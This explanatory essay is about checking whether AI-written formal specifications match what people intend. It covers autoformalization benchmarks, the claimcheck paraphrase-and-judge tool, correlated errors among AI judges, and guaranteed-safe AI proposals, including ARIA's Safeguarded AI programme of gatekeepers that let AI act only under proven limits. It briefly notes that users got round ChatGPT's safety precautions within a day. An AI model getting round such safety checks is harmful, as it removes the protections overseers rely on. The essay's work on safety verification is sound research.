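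The review also raised questions that only the airline could settle. The policy says passengers may get a refund after a five-hour delay, but it does not make clear whether this includes those who still took the flight. An AI model has to choose a reading or leave the point out, and either could look faithful to the text.

Results from a related task suggest that how a tool presents rules can greatly affect how accurately people review them. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) tested a tool that summarises which requests a cloud access policy allows in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*. On the hardest part of reviewing a policy change, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93%. Amazon could run a similar experiment by planting errors such as "more than 12" in translated policies and counting how many the owners find.

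Recent additions to the service make such a test more urgent. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced tests that the system writes from the owner's document. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a feature that changes the rules until they pass the owner's tests. Both save work, but if an owner approves an incorrect generated test, the system may change a correct rule to match it.

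### How often AI translations go wrong

Independent measurements of autoformalization give much lower figures than 99%, though the tasks require more than a cautious verdict on an answer. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) used 218,871 pairs of English requirements and LTL formulas from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices. They trained a small AI model on most of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

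Their model first writes a stilted form of English with words such as "always" and "until", which a fixed program converts into LTL. Another program then checks that the formula is satisfiable, meaning at least one trace obeys it, and non-trivial, meaning at least one trace breaks it. If the formula fails, the system tries to repair it. After any repairs, 86.2% of the outputs passed these checks, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula, so about two-thirds of those that passed were wrong by this standard.

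Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the errors that the checks had missed. In 41%, the operators applied to the wrong part of the sentence, as when "(p U q) → r" was written instead of "p U (q → r)". Another 28% came from confusing similar operators, often "until" and its weak version, a mistake that half the Brown students had also made.

The 27.8% should not be taken as the error rate of current AI. The general-purpose models in the comparison dated from 2024 and scored only 7% to 15%, often because they used variable names outside the list they were given. A formula can also differ from the reference and still be a fair reading of an ambiguous sentence. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) reports 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered sets of requirements for finite traces, but only after its researchers removed 48.43% of the original benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. AI translation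 evidently works well when a sentence has one clear meaning, but real policies often contain the kind of ambiguous or inconsistent sentence that the researchers removed.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a harder problem. They gave three models, including GPT-5.5, a requirement and a program that was supposed to meet it, and asked for a formal specification. In 903 cases the program was wrong, but the models were not told this. A faithful specification should make verification fail in these cases.

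Wang and colleagues classed each model's specifications as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. The true share is probably higher, because their automatic method could not classify 42% of GPT-5.5's grammatically correct specifications, some of which may have been right. They had also switched off the models' extended reasoning. Most worryingly, 3.7% to 9.2% of the wrong programs passed verification, depending on the model. In these cases, the specification had usually copied the program's mistake rather than just being too weak.

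### Satisfiable, verified and still wrong

Checking that a formula is satisfiable, or that a program conforms to it, does not test whether the formula matches what the stakeholders want. In the parental leave example, "Full-time employees with *less* than 12 months of service are eligible" is satisfiable and non-trivial, although it reverses the policy. Suppose also that a payroll program grants leave only to employees with more than 12 months of service, and an AI model reads the program while writing the specification. If the model copies "more than 12", the program will pass verification, and employees with exactly 12 months will be denied leave they are entitled to.

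Agreement between several translations is better evidence, but AI models can misread a requirement in the same way, just as reviewers can. Acar and Goldweber, who also work at Amazon, discuss the requirement "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated" in *Safe Autoformalization* (2026). An AI model might translate it into four different formulas. The weakest accepts any valid credential. Only one requires proof of authorisation for payments in particular, as the card industry's security standard does. In 20 cases judged by experts, picking the most common translation was unsafe 25% of the time.

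Their alternative is to order the candidate formulas from strongest to weakest and compare each with the next. At each step, an AI model judges whether the extra cases that the weaker formula allows still satisfy the original requirement. This method made no unsafe choices in the 20 cases, but it made at least three in a check of 152 further requirements.

For the leave policy, "if at least 12 months, eligible" and "if more than 12 months, eligible" differ only in whether a full-time employee who has worked exactly 12 months can be refused leave. A personnel manager could say at once whether that refusal is acceptable, without seeing either formula. Acar and Goldweber asked an AI model such questions, so their results don't show how well policy owners would answer them.

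## claimcheck: comparing a machine's paraphrase with the original request

Acar and Goldweber let an AI model stand in for the policy owner on one narrow question at a time, whereas claimcheck, a tool from October 2026, leaves the whole comparison between a specification and its requirement to AI models. One model translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the two English texts. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) found in *claimcheck* that this worked better than showing one model both the requirement and the specification, except when that model was very good at the task. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. But on one of the four languages they tested, claimcheck missed almost three times as many wrong specifications as a well-briefed single model.

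### Why the first model works blind

A model that sees both the request and the specification knows what the specification is supposed to mean before reading it. Suppose the request is to sort a list, but the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so an empty list would always satisfy it. A model that has just read "sort a list" may overlook this because it expects the specification to describe sorting. The readers in the Brown study who supplied a missing "always" made much the same mistake.

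Developers could tell the model to ignore the requirement while it reads the specification, but it might not obey. claimcheck withholds the requirement instead.

One of the paper's examples is a program that should remove the front element of a list. Its specification is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the central line is

a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]

Here `a` is the original list and `c` is the result. Dafny counts positions from 0 and leaves out the end position, so the left-hand side is everything in `a` except the last element. For the list 7, 8, 9, the result should be 8, 9, but the specification requires 7, 8. A program that drops the last element satisfies this specification, and Dafny will verify it.

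The first model wrote that c contains all the elements except the last one. The second model compared this with the requirement and rejected the specification, explaining that it removed the last element instead of the first. Someone who can't read Dafny could check that explanation in seconds.

The first model was not completely blind, however, because the specification included the program's name, "remove_front". The name did no harm here, but an informative name could bias a paraphrase just as seeing the requirement would. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system that also had a model describe specifications in English, changed the name to "foo" in one of its other checks. claimcheck could easily do the same.

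### A test that gives no credit for spotting edits

The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a specification. Of these, 362 are in Dafny and come from 62 textbook programs in Clover's test set. The rest come from university competition problems stated in languages for computer-checked proofs: 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq.

Researchers usually create incorrect specifications by altering correct ones. A judge can then score well by noticing that a specification looks odd, without working out what it means. Amster and colleagues therefore added 1,029 harmless rewrites, which change the text of a specification but not its meaning. The table shows versions of one Dafny pair for a program that swaps two integers, x and y, with starting values X and Y.

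| Requirement | Specification | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two integers | x ends as Y; y ends as X | yes |
| Swap the two integers | the same two conditions joined by "and" | yes (harmless rewrite) |
| Swap the two integers | the same, but only for X = 0 | no |
| Swap the two integers | x ends as X; y ends as Y | no |
| Assign the second integer to the first | x ends as Y; y ends as X | no |

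Dafny and Lean each proved that every harmless rewrite in their own language was equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used rewrites that are valid for any statement, such as adding a double negation.

All 182 mismatched Dafny pairs pass verification, because in each of them the code obeys the specification.

### Scores and ablations

Amster and colleagues measured performance by macro recall:

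macro recall = ½ × (share of right specifications accepted + share of wrong specifications rejected)

A judge that approves everything scores 50%, however few of the specifications are wrong. The table gives the results in percent.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, plain question | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| One model, better informed | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
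| claimcheck, judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The better-informed model received the same two lists as claimcheck's judge, one of rewrites that don't change the meaning and one of mismatches to look for. It is the fairer comparison because it separates the effect of the two-step method from the effect of the lists. claimcheck beat it by 4.2 to 6.0 points, a statistically significant difference in all four languages.

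The researchers then changed one part of the tool at a time. When they showed the first model the requirement, macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the share of wrong specifications caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. This is good evidence that hiding the requirement from the first model helps, especially in catching errors. Removing some of the harmless rewrites from the judge's list made almost no difference, so the judge was not just looking up the answers there.

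More surprisingly, the judge did worse when it saw the specification alongside the paraphrase. It rejected more correct specifications, perhaps because the unfamiliar notation gave it more to object to. Removing the paraphrase from this setup lowered the score by a further 2.8 to 6.0 points.

The choice of judge mattered more than any of this. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, macro recall on Lean rose from 55% for the plain question to 82% with claimcheck. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest of the four judges tested, scored 92% to 96% as a better-informed single model, and claimcheck changed that score by less than a point in every language. Used alone, it scored higher in all four languages than claimcheck did with the standard judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

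These comparisons between judges used the weaker version of claimcheck, in which the judge also sees the specification, so the main version might still have helped Gemini a little. But models more capable than these four were already available, and they would probably gain no more from the extra step than Gemini did. The benchmark may also be too easy to show a difference between very good judges.

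### Fewer false alarms, more missed errors

Macro recall treats both kinds of error as equally bad. On Lean, claimcheck accepted about 87% of the right specifications, up from about 71% for the better-informed single model. But the share of wrong specifications it caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%. Suppose those rates apply to 1,000 specifications, of which 200 are wrong:

| | Better-informed single model | claimcheck |
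|---|---|---|
| Wrong specifications accepted | 8 | 23 |
| Right specifications rejected | 236 | 101 |

claimcheck avoids 135 false alarms at the price of 15 more wrong acceptances. It is the better choice only if a wrong acceptance costs less than about nine times as much as a wrong rejection. For a robot working near people, a wrong acceptance can easily cost more than that.

With the single model, however, more than half of the alarms in this example are false, and engineers may stop taking them seriously. A cautious team could run both checks and look again at anything either one rejects. This would catch at least as many errors as the better check alone, but it would also produce more false alarms than either.

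The other languages had no comparable drop. The share of wrong specifications caught rose from 92.3% to 94.5% on Dafny and fell by at most 3.3 points on Isabelle and Rocq. A likely reason is that just over half of the wrong Lean specifications had a different number or a change such as "at least" to "more than", which a paraphrase can easily blur. The wrong Isabelle and Rocq specifications had no errors of these kinds, and most stated the exact opposite of the right one, which is much easier to notice.

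An earlier comparison in *Mathesis* (2025) found the reverse. A model shown both texts accepted every correct Lean statement, but 27% of the statements it accepted were wrong. Checking through a paraphrase instead cut that share to 7% but rejected half of the correct statements. Whether a paraphrase makes the check stricter or more lenient evidently depends on the models and their instructions, so a team should measure both error rates on its own specifications.

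### Errors that disappear in English

claimcheck can only find a difference that survives translation into English. The second warehouse formula,

G(near → F[0,1](stopped U ¬near))

wrongly requires the person to leave eventually. A natural paraphrase would be "whenever a person is near, the robot stops within one second and stays stopped until nobody is near". This is almost word for word the original requirement, so the judge would presumably accept it. The corrected formula, with the weak until, could get the same paraphrase. To expose the mistake, the first model would have to add "and at some point nobody is near", which is more pedantic than good English usually is.

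*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* includes a similar case from a method that also has one model describe an assertion and another compare the description with the original. The requirement was that a list should hold the inserted element at the given position. One formal version could crash when the inserted element was null, Java's value for "nothing". Its English description, that the element there "equals the inserted element", did not reveal the problem, and the second model gave it a perfect score. Running the assertion on automatically generated inputs exposed the problem.

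A model can even repair an error without seeing the requirement if it has learned what such texts normally say. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted errors in translated manuals for farm machinery and had a model translate them back into English for an English-speaking reader to check. After the model was trained on the same manufacturer's manuals, its translations hid many errors that had previously been visible, especially where "must" had become "should" or "may". Yet standard scores for translation quality rose. A company that trained a paraphrasing model on its own specifications might therefore get smoother paraphrases that reveal fewer errors.

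Related evidence comes from translation in the other direction, from English into Lean. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) gave AI models false mathematical statements to translate, and the models often turned them into true ones. In one case, a model changed the kind of number a variable could be, which made the statement vacuously true. Models specially trained for such translation made this kind of error much more often than general-purpose models, the kind claimcheck uses.

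### No stakeholder in the test

No stakeholders took part in the claimcheck study. The tool treats a written requirement as the standard, so it can find errors in translating the requirement into a specification, but not errors in the requirement itself. For example, if the warehouse requirement does not mention sensor failure, a specification with the same gap will pass.

The textbook programs and competition problems were also much shorter and more precisely worded than most safety requirements, and none of the pairs tested a temporal or probabilistic safety property. In one of the dressing robot's requirements, "timely" was interpreted as "within 30 seconds". A judge comparing the two phrases would have no way to know whether they matched.

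The explanations claimcheck gives could still help stakeholders. Deciding whether a program should remove the first element or the last is easier than reviewing a whole paraphrase, and English comments did not measurably help the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. But stakeholders would see an explanation only when the judge flags a discrepancy, and nobody has tested how well stakeholders would respond.

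The closest evidence comes from studies of people using machine translation into languages they can't read, and it is mixed. Oksanen describes a study of 52 users in which translating the text back into their own language (back-translation) raised their confidence but not the quality of their translations. In another study, English speakers decided whether a Spanish translation was good enough to share, and back-translation improved their decisions more than any other feedback tested.

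### When AI models share a blind spot

Withholding the requirement from the model that writes the paraphrase removes one reason for AI models to make the same mistake, but they can still do so because they learn from similar data. Suppose a model formalises Ryanair's refund policy to allow refunds even for passengers who took a badly delayed flight, which the policy leaves unclear. The paraphrase will accurately include this rule, and a judge model that interprets the policy the same way will find no discrepancy.

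claimcheck's benchmark could not reveal this problem, because its errors were deliberate alterations and not misreadings by an AI model. Using Gemini for both the paraphrase and the judgment changed the scores by at most 1.1 points, but no AI model had written the specifications.

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications for programming contest problems. It accepted 49 of the 191 wrong ones (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 correct ones (8%). The better-informed single model in the claimcheck study missed only 8% of the wrong Dafny pairs. The models and problems differed, but a model probably has more trouble finding its own errors than planted ones.

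A blind paraphrase might have helped catch some of these errors. One problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common divisor greater than 1, but the model's specification only required that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6 even though both are divisible by 3. "Not both even" and "no common divisor" are clearly different in English, so claimcheck might well have caught the mistake, although nobody has tried it on these specifications.

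Adding a judge from another company may not help much. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge Lean translations of textbook mathematics. Gemini accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so requiring both to agree changed little. Human reviewers confirmed about 96% of the acceptances they checked, compared with 77% to 81% of the rejections. But when GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, only 4 of its 54 rejections were translation errors. As the models that write specifications improve, most rejections from a judge that doesn't improve with them will be false alarms.

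Two other studies from 2026 measured how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The three were therefore worth about 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges.

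*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to claimcheck's second step. Models decided whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. People also disagree about many of the sentences in the task, but requirements often contain such sentences too.

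Researchers disagree about how much it helps to choose judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among leading models. The leading models they tested shared few errors with weaker, openly available ones. Mixing the two groups made the panel's errors more independent, but on one set of answers the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

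Voting can help even when programs share errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of programmers. As in the original, the programs tended to fail together, but a majority vote still made the results more reliable.

Evidence from outside the models may be more useful than another judge. Agarwal and colleagues knew that the 49 accepted specifications were wrong from running them on test cases from the programming contests, including inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. People who work beside a warehouse robot could supply similar cases, such as a colleague who sits down next to it and doesn't leave.

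## Guaranteed-safe AI: what the affected public would have to check

Guaranteed-safe AI is a proposal to let powerful AI systems act only with a guarantee that the risk is low enough. Limits on probability, such as how often a robot may hurt someone, are central to it. A single case can't show that such a limit is wrong, as it can for a rule about stopping, because one injury is compatible with almost any limit. The affected public would have to accept a formula, a probability, a definition of harm and a mathematical model of the world, and the proposal leaves open how they would check any of these.

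### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

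A rule about people getting hurt needs a world model, because someone has to predict what a command will lead to, whereas a rule about a program's outputs, such as "never send the command for full speed", does not. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance for very capable systems. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got round its safety precautions within a day.

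AI is already making the verifier's job easier. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol*, AI agents proved key security properties of parts of Signal, a messaging protocol, in a four-week project. The same system correctly failed to verify older versions with known flaws. People don't have to read such proofs, since a short program can check them. But trust then concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, as Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme plan from May 2026.

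### Who writes the specification and who approves it

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything people might want, in every context). The levels between include hand-written rules for limited properties and specifications that AI assembles from parts people have audited. The ranking is based on how much safety each kind would give if it worked, not on how easily the public could read it. At level 4, for example, the top of the specification is a logical formula, but a neural network defines concepts such as harm. Someone could understand "the probability of harm stays below this limit" and still not know what the network classifies as harm.

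A program could also learn a specification from people's choices. But the same choices usually fit many different sets of preferences, and the learned specification is rarely readable.

Under the proposal, the risk criteria "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation", and domain experts would audit some kinds of world model in full. Regulators and outside observers could inspect the specification and challenge the developer's assumptions, which Dalrymple and colleagues say would make democratic oversight easier. That would be an improvement on AI systems that companies train and test in secret. But the proposal doesn't explain how the deliberation would work, or how participants would know that the formula matched what they had agreed.

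### What one in a million allows

Suppose the public agrees that warehouse robots may cause at most one serious harm per million operating hours. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing such limits in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to temporal logic. With time in hours, and in notation close to PCTL, an engineer might write

P≤0.000001 (F[0,1] harm)

The formula means that the probability of a serious harm within the next hour is at most one in a million. If 10,000 robots each run for 5,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 50 million robot-hours a year. If each robot is exactly at the limit every hour, the fleet will cause about 50 serious harms a year.

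"One in a million" and "50 a year" describe the same fleet, though the first sounds much safer. If 50,000 people work alongside the robots and share the risk equally, each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm every year, or about 4% over a forty-year career. The formula doesn't include the number of workers, so even a worker who can read it can't calculate their own risk from it alone.

"Harm" is a yes-or-no signal in this formula, as "near" was in the earlier ones, and somebody has to define it. A crushed hand surely counts, but it is less clear whether a back injury does if the worker got it by hurrying to keep up with the robots. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about such cases. They also warn against measurable substitutes for harm, because a capable AI system may satisfy the substitute without preventing the harm. If only injuries treated in hospital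 counted, a system that planned the robots' work could meet the limit by causing more injuries of other kinds.

Ammann's plan mentions limits on harm relative to what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. Suppose the forklifts that the robots replace would have caused 80 serious harms a year. A rule that the robots must do no worse would allow 80 harms instead of 50. To approve that rule, people would have to accept an estimate of the harm forklifts would have caused in warehouses that no longer use them.

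### A valid proof about the wrong world

Dalrymple and colleagues consider probabilistic programs a promising way to write world models. These are programs that make random choices, so they describe how likely different outcomes are. Here is a very simple one for a single operating hour, in which one person steps in front of the robot:

```
camera_misses  = true with probability 0.001
scanner_misses = true with probability 0.001
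harm = camera_misses and scanner_misses
```

The program chooses the two values separately, so the probability that both sensors miss the person is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A verifier can therefore prove that the robot meets the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same calculation for a pair of redundant components, provided that their failures are independent.

Now suppose that dust affects both sensors, so that when the camera misses someone, the scanner misses them too one time in a hundred. The second line should then be

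```
scanner_misses = true with probability 0.01 if camera_misses,
                 otherwise with probability 0.00099
```

The scanner still misses one person in 1,000 overall, so testing each sensor separately wouldn't reveal the problem. But the probability that both sensors miss a person is now 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, so the fleet will cause about 500 serious harms a year instead of 50.

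The original proof is still valid, because it is about the original program. Nothing in that program looks wrong, either. A reviewer would have to notice that the second line doesn't depend on the first, and such omissions are easy to overlook. A paraphrase might not help, because "Each sensor misses one person in a thousand" is true of both versions.

The program also assumes that someone steps in front of the robot once an hour. Workers used to the robots may do it five times an hour, which would multiply the harms by about five. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example of people driving more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

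Their main answer to such problems is that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved to meet its specification over n steps will do so in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a robot that runs 5,000 hours a year, with one step per hour, this gives 99.5% if ε is one in a million but only 0.7% if ε is one in a thousand. These are worst-case figures, since many errors in a model do no harm. Someone still has to estimate ε, because it can't be derived from the proof. It is hard to see how anyone could justify an estimate as low as one in a million for a model of how their colleagues behave.

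Modellers can avoid guessing how likely each behaviour is by requiring the proof to cover every behaviour in a given set. For instance, the model might allow a person to walk in any direction at up to two metres a second. The guarantee then holds for anyone who stays within those limits, but not for someone who runs. If the model allows people to do anything, including jumping onto a moving robot, perhaps only a robot that never moves can be proved safe. Deciding which behaviours to leave out is therefore a safety decision, and the people on the warehouse floor probably know more about those behaviours than the modeller does.

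### Why examples help less

The evidence on how well people understand probabilistic specifications is mostly indirect. Participants in the Brown, Lincoln Laboratory and Vienna experiments and in the tests of PICK were not asked to read probabilistic formulas. The dressing-robot project used probabilities but did not measure how well readers understood them. People would probably find rules with probabilities at least as hard as the Lincoln Laboratory rules, on which participants averaged 45% and 65%, but this is a guess. A world model written as a program could be easier or harder to review than a formula.

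Judging single examples, as in PICK, was the most promising method for people who couldn't read a rule, but it is hard to apply to a specification that limits the rate of harm. A run in which a robot breaks someone's leg is unacceptable to that person, but a specification that allows one harm per million hours permits it. A reviewer learns almost nothing about the rate from a run without an accident.

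Even a full year of the fleet's records would leave some doubt about whether it meets the limit. If accidents are independent, a fleet that exactly meets the limit will cause between 36 and 64 serious harms in about 95% of years.

Testing in advance is no easier. It takes about three million hours without a serious harm to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million hours. That would take one robot 600 years. The whole fleet could do it in about three weeks, but this would mean testing on the people the limit is meant to protect. In the dusty warehouses, those three weeks would bring about 30 serious harms. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system in use for signs that its world model is wrong, with a backup that can take over safely. Monitoring would probably catch an error this large quickly, but perhaps only after people had been hurt.

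### One sentence, several limits

A stakeholder can still judge a summary of what would happen across a fleet. This matters because "at most one serious harm per million operating hours" has several reasonable meanings. The table shows what three of them allow. The last column is for someone who was told that the limit meant 50 harms a year and took 50 as the maximum.

| Situation | Average over all the fleet's hours | Limit for every robot in every hour | Ceiling of 50 expected harms a year |
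|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the hours are at night, with 5.5 harms per million; the other hours have 0.5 | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| The fleet doubles, with 1 harm per million in every hour | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| The fleet halves, with 2 harms per million in every hour | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |

A robot company, a union of night workers and an insurer could all agree to the English sentence while each had a different column in mind. The night workers would then face 11 times the day shift's risk under a rule they had approved.

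The PCTL formula also differs in meaning, because its limit applies to one hour that begins in one particular situation. If an engineer puts "always" in front of the formula, the limit must hold even when someone has just fallen in front of a robot, and a fleet that is safe enough on average could easily fail that test.

The TCAS II committee could have a notation revised until its own reviewers could use it, but a specification for a technology that affects millions of people has to satisfy groups that never meet. If 20 groups each independently have a 90% chance of interpreting a paraphrase of a formula correctly, the chance that all 20 do is 12%. That chance is higher if groups tend to make the same mistakes, but then when one group is wrong, many others probably are too. Even within one company, "Prioritize VIP traffic" can mean different things to the networking and billing teams, as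 Krentsel and colleagues point out.

A better AI model would not remove such differences. Dougherty and colleagues argue in *How to solve secure program synthesis* that an AI aligned with society's values wouldn't answer every design question the way each person would like. Otherwise, every disagreement between an engineering manager and a product manager would mean that one of them had the wrong values.

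Groups that agree on the meaning may still want different limits. Ammann's plan calls for diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks, and for bargaining methods that combine their preferences. But a compromise between "one per million" and "two per million" means little if the two sides are counting different things, so someone should first ask each group about cases like the night shift. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ, and a night worker can object to the night-shift case without knowing formal logic.

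### Leaving the reading to experts

Most people would leave checking the formula and the world model to someone they trust, as passengers do with aircraft. Krentsel and colleagues expect these delegates to get detailed feedback from users. An engineer acting for the night workers could ask whether the two sensors fail independently, a question few of the workers would think to raise.

Experts make mistakes too, even on a short piece of mathematics. Symbolic Software (2026) reports that the specification in libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library, used a wrong rounding constant for decompression in ML-KEM, an encryption standard. This is one side's account from a bitter dispute with the library's developers. Reviewers could compare that specification with the published standard, but there is no published standard for how people behave in a warehouse.

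Microsoft Research's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) recommends small tests of the specification itself, such as checking that it requires the output 1, 2, 3 when a program sorts 3, 1, 2. Expert readers of a world model could similarly check what it predicts for a dusty aisle or a running child.

Knowing about sensors also doesn't entitle anyone to decide whether 50 serious harms a year are acceptable, or whether the night shift should bear most of them. Delegation can hide that decision inside a technical review. It can also leave a misunderstanding undetected, because the public approves the English sentence and the experts check the formula against their own reading of it, but nobody checks that the two groups understand the sentence the same way.

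The public would do better to judge the consequences, such as the yearly number of harms and who suffers them. Experts appointed by rival parties could then check whether those consequences follow from the formula and look for faults in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that guaranteed-safe AI will help parties who don't trust one another to cooperate, as verification has done for nuclear treaties. This is plausible for the proof itself, because each side can run its own checker. But the union's engineer needs access to a warehouse to find out whether dust blinds both sensors. Rival experts may also overlook the same assumption if they learned from the same textbooks.

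### The UK programme and the review tools

The largest public effort in this area is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed with £59 million. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple launched it and stayed on as an adviser after Nora Ammann took over as director.

ARIA originally planned to demonstrate a "gatekeeper", a system that would let frontier AI act in safety-critical settings only under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for requiring one. It has largely given this up. Ammann explains in her plan that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The agency moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to general tools for modelling and proof. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), by November 2025 those tools were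 also meant for verifying software and hardware and for controlling physical systems.

ARIA has also cancelled a second round of funding for applications to physical systems, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, although existing projects will run to completion. One existing project's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. Such interviews are a good way to find out what a model should contain, but they don't show whether the interviewees could check the finished model. The focus is now on cybersecurity, and a funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited teams to build verified security-critical components or to attack them.

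This is a reasonable response to the speed of AI progress, and secure software would benefit almost everyone. But it postpones the hardest part of validation. Specialists can judge many security properties, but a limit on injuries from robots or on power cuts needs the consent of non-specialists. One strand of the programme, on human interfaces, aims to help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Another strand covers public deliberation. Ammann wants it to produce specifications close to what "affected publics would endorse on reflection", which is a much higher standard than approval of a paraphrase.

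Smaller organisations are working on specification review more directly. *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, by the US nonprofit Atlas Computing, sets out a plan for AI tools that help people understand and compare specifications and find edge cases. Schmidt Sciences, a funder, describes a tool for generating, reviewing and validating specifications of computer code in *Evan Miyazono*, its profile of the nonprofit's founder. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2025) announced a grant to build prototypes, starting with descriptions of cryptography, and said a researcher had been hired for ten months to work on them.

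A year later, *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2026) described a new strategy of setting up organisations to deal with neglected AI risks, and did not mention the tool. But Atlas has kept working on the subject. *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* invited people to join part-time projects, run with Apart Research, on eliciting and validating specifications. Dougherty and colleagues report that Mike Dodds of Galois is setting up another organisation to work on the difficulty of specifications. They regard the problem as mainly one of human-computer interaction and want developers to build many different tools and test them on users. The field needs such tests most, provided that they include wrong specifications.

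### Can it work at all?

Even people who like formal methods disagree about guaranteed-safe AI. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2026) calls it "always controversial scifi", though the newsletter supports Safeguarded AI.

The main objection is that proofs are about symbols, and the physical world where people get hurt is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues' best argument is their reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A company that relies on testing also assumes something about dust, and may not have written that assumption down. But stating an assumption helps only if someone who knows about dust reads it.

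They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI system able to reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. A system can be good at reaching its own goals without predicting every way it might hurt people, and its knowledge may be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit.

A system can have a safety property that cannot be proved from the axioms used to describe it. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof from a set of first-order axioms only if the statement is true in every possible world that fits those axioms. A robot may be safe in the actual warehouse, but if the axioms also fit a dustier one where it is dangerous, they cannot be used to prove that it is safe. Adding an axiom that there is no dust makes a proof possible, but somebody still has to check that the actual warehouse is free of dust.

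In September 2026 Krentsel and colleagues argued more broadly that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that there is no requirement gap, meaning a mismatch between requirements and what stakeholders want. People can't judge every possible run, so certification would require predicting their judgments. A program trained on past judgments might match all of them and still be wrong about new cases. A formal definition of those judgments would have to capture unstated knowledge and changes of mind, which would amount to a simulator of human beings.

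In one of their proposal's more ambitious ideas, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification might define harm by how a group of wise people would hypothetically judge an outcome. A serious problem is that this definition needs the kind of simulator that Krentsel and colleagues say nobody knows how to build, and the public would then have to validate it.

The argument is weaker against modest versions of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues also consider conservative specifications, which forbid some acceptable behaviour to be sure of excluding everything dangerous. Nobody then has to show that the specification matches acceptable behaviour exactly, only that everything it permits is acceptable. That is easier, but it can still go wrong. Even a rule that seems very cautious, such as "never move while a person is in the room", could leave a warehouse robot blocking the exit during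 a fire.

The proposal is most convincing for narrow tasks, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, which biologists can check and extend without reading formal logic. But they could leave a pathogen off the list, and the public would still depend on them to notice the omission.
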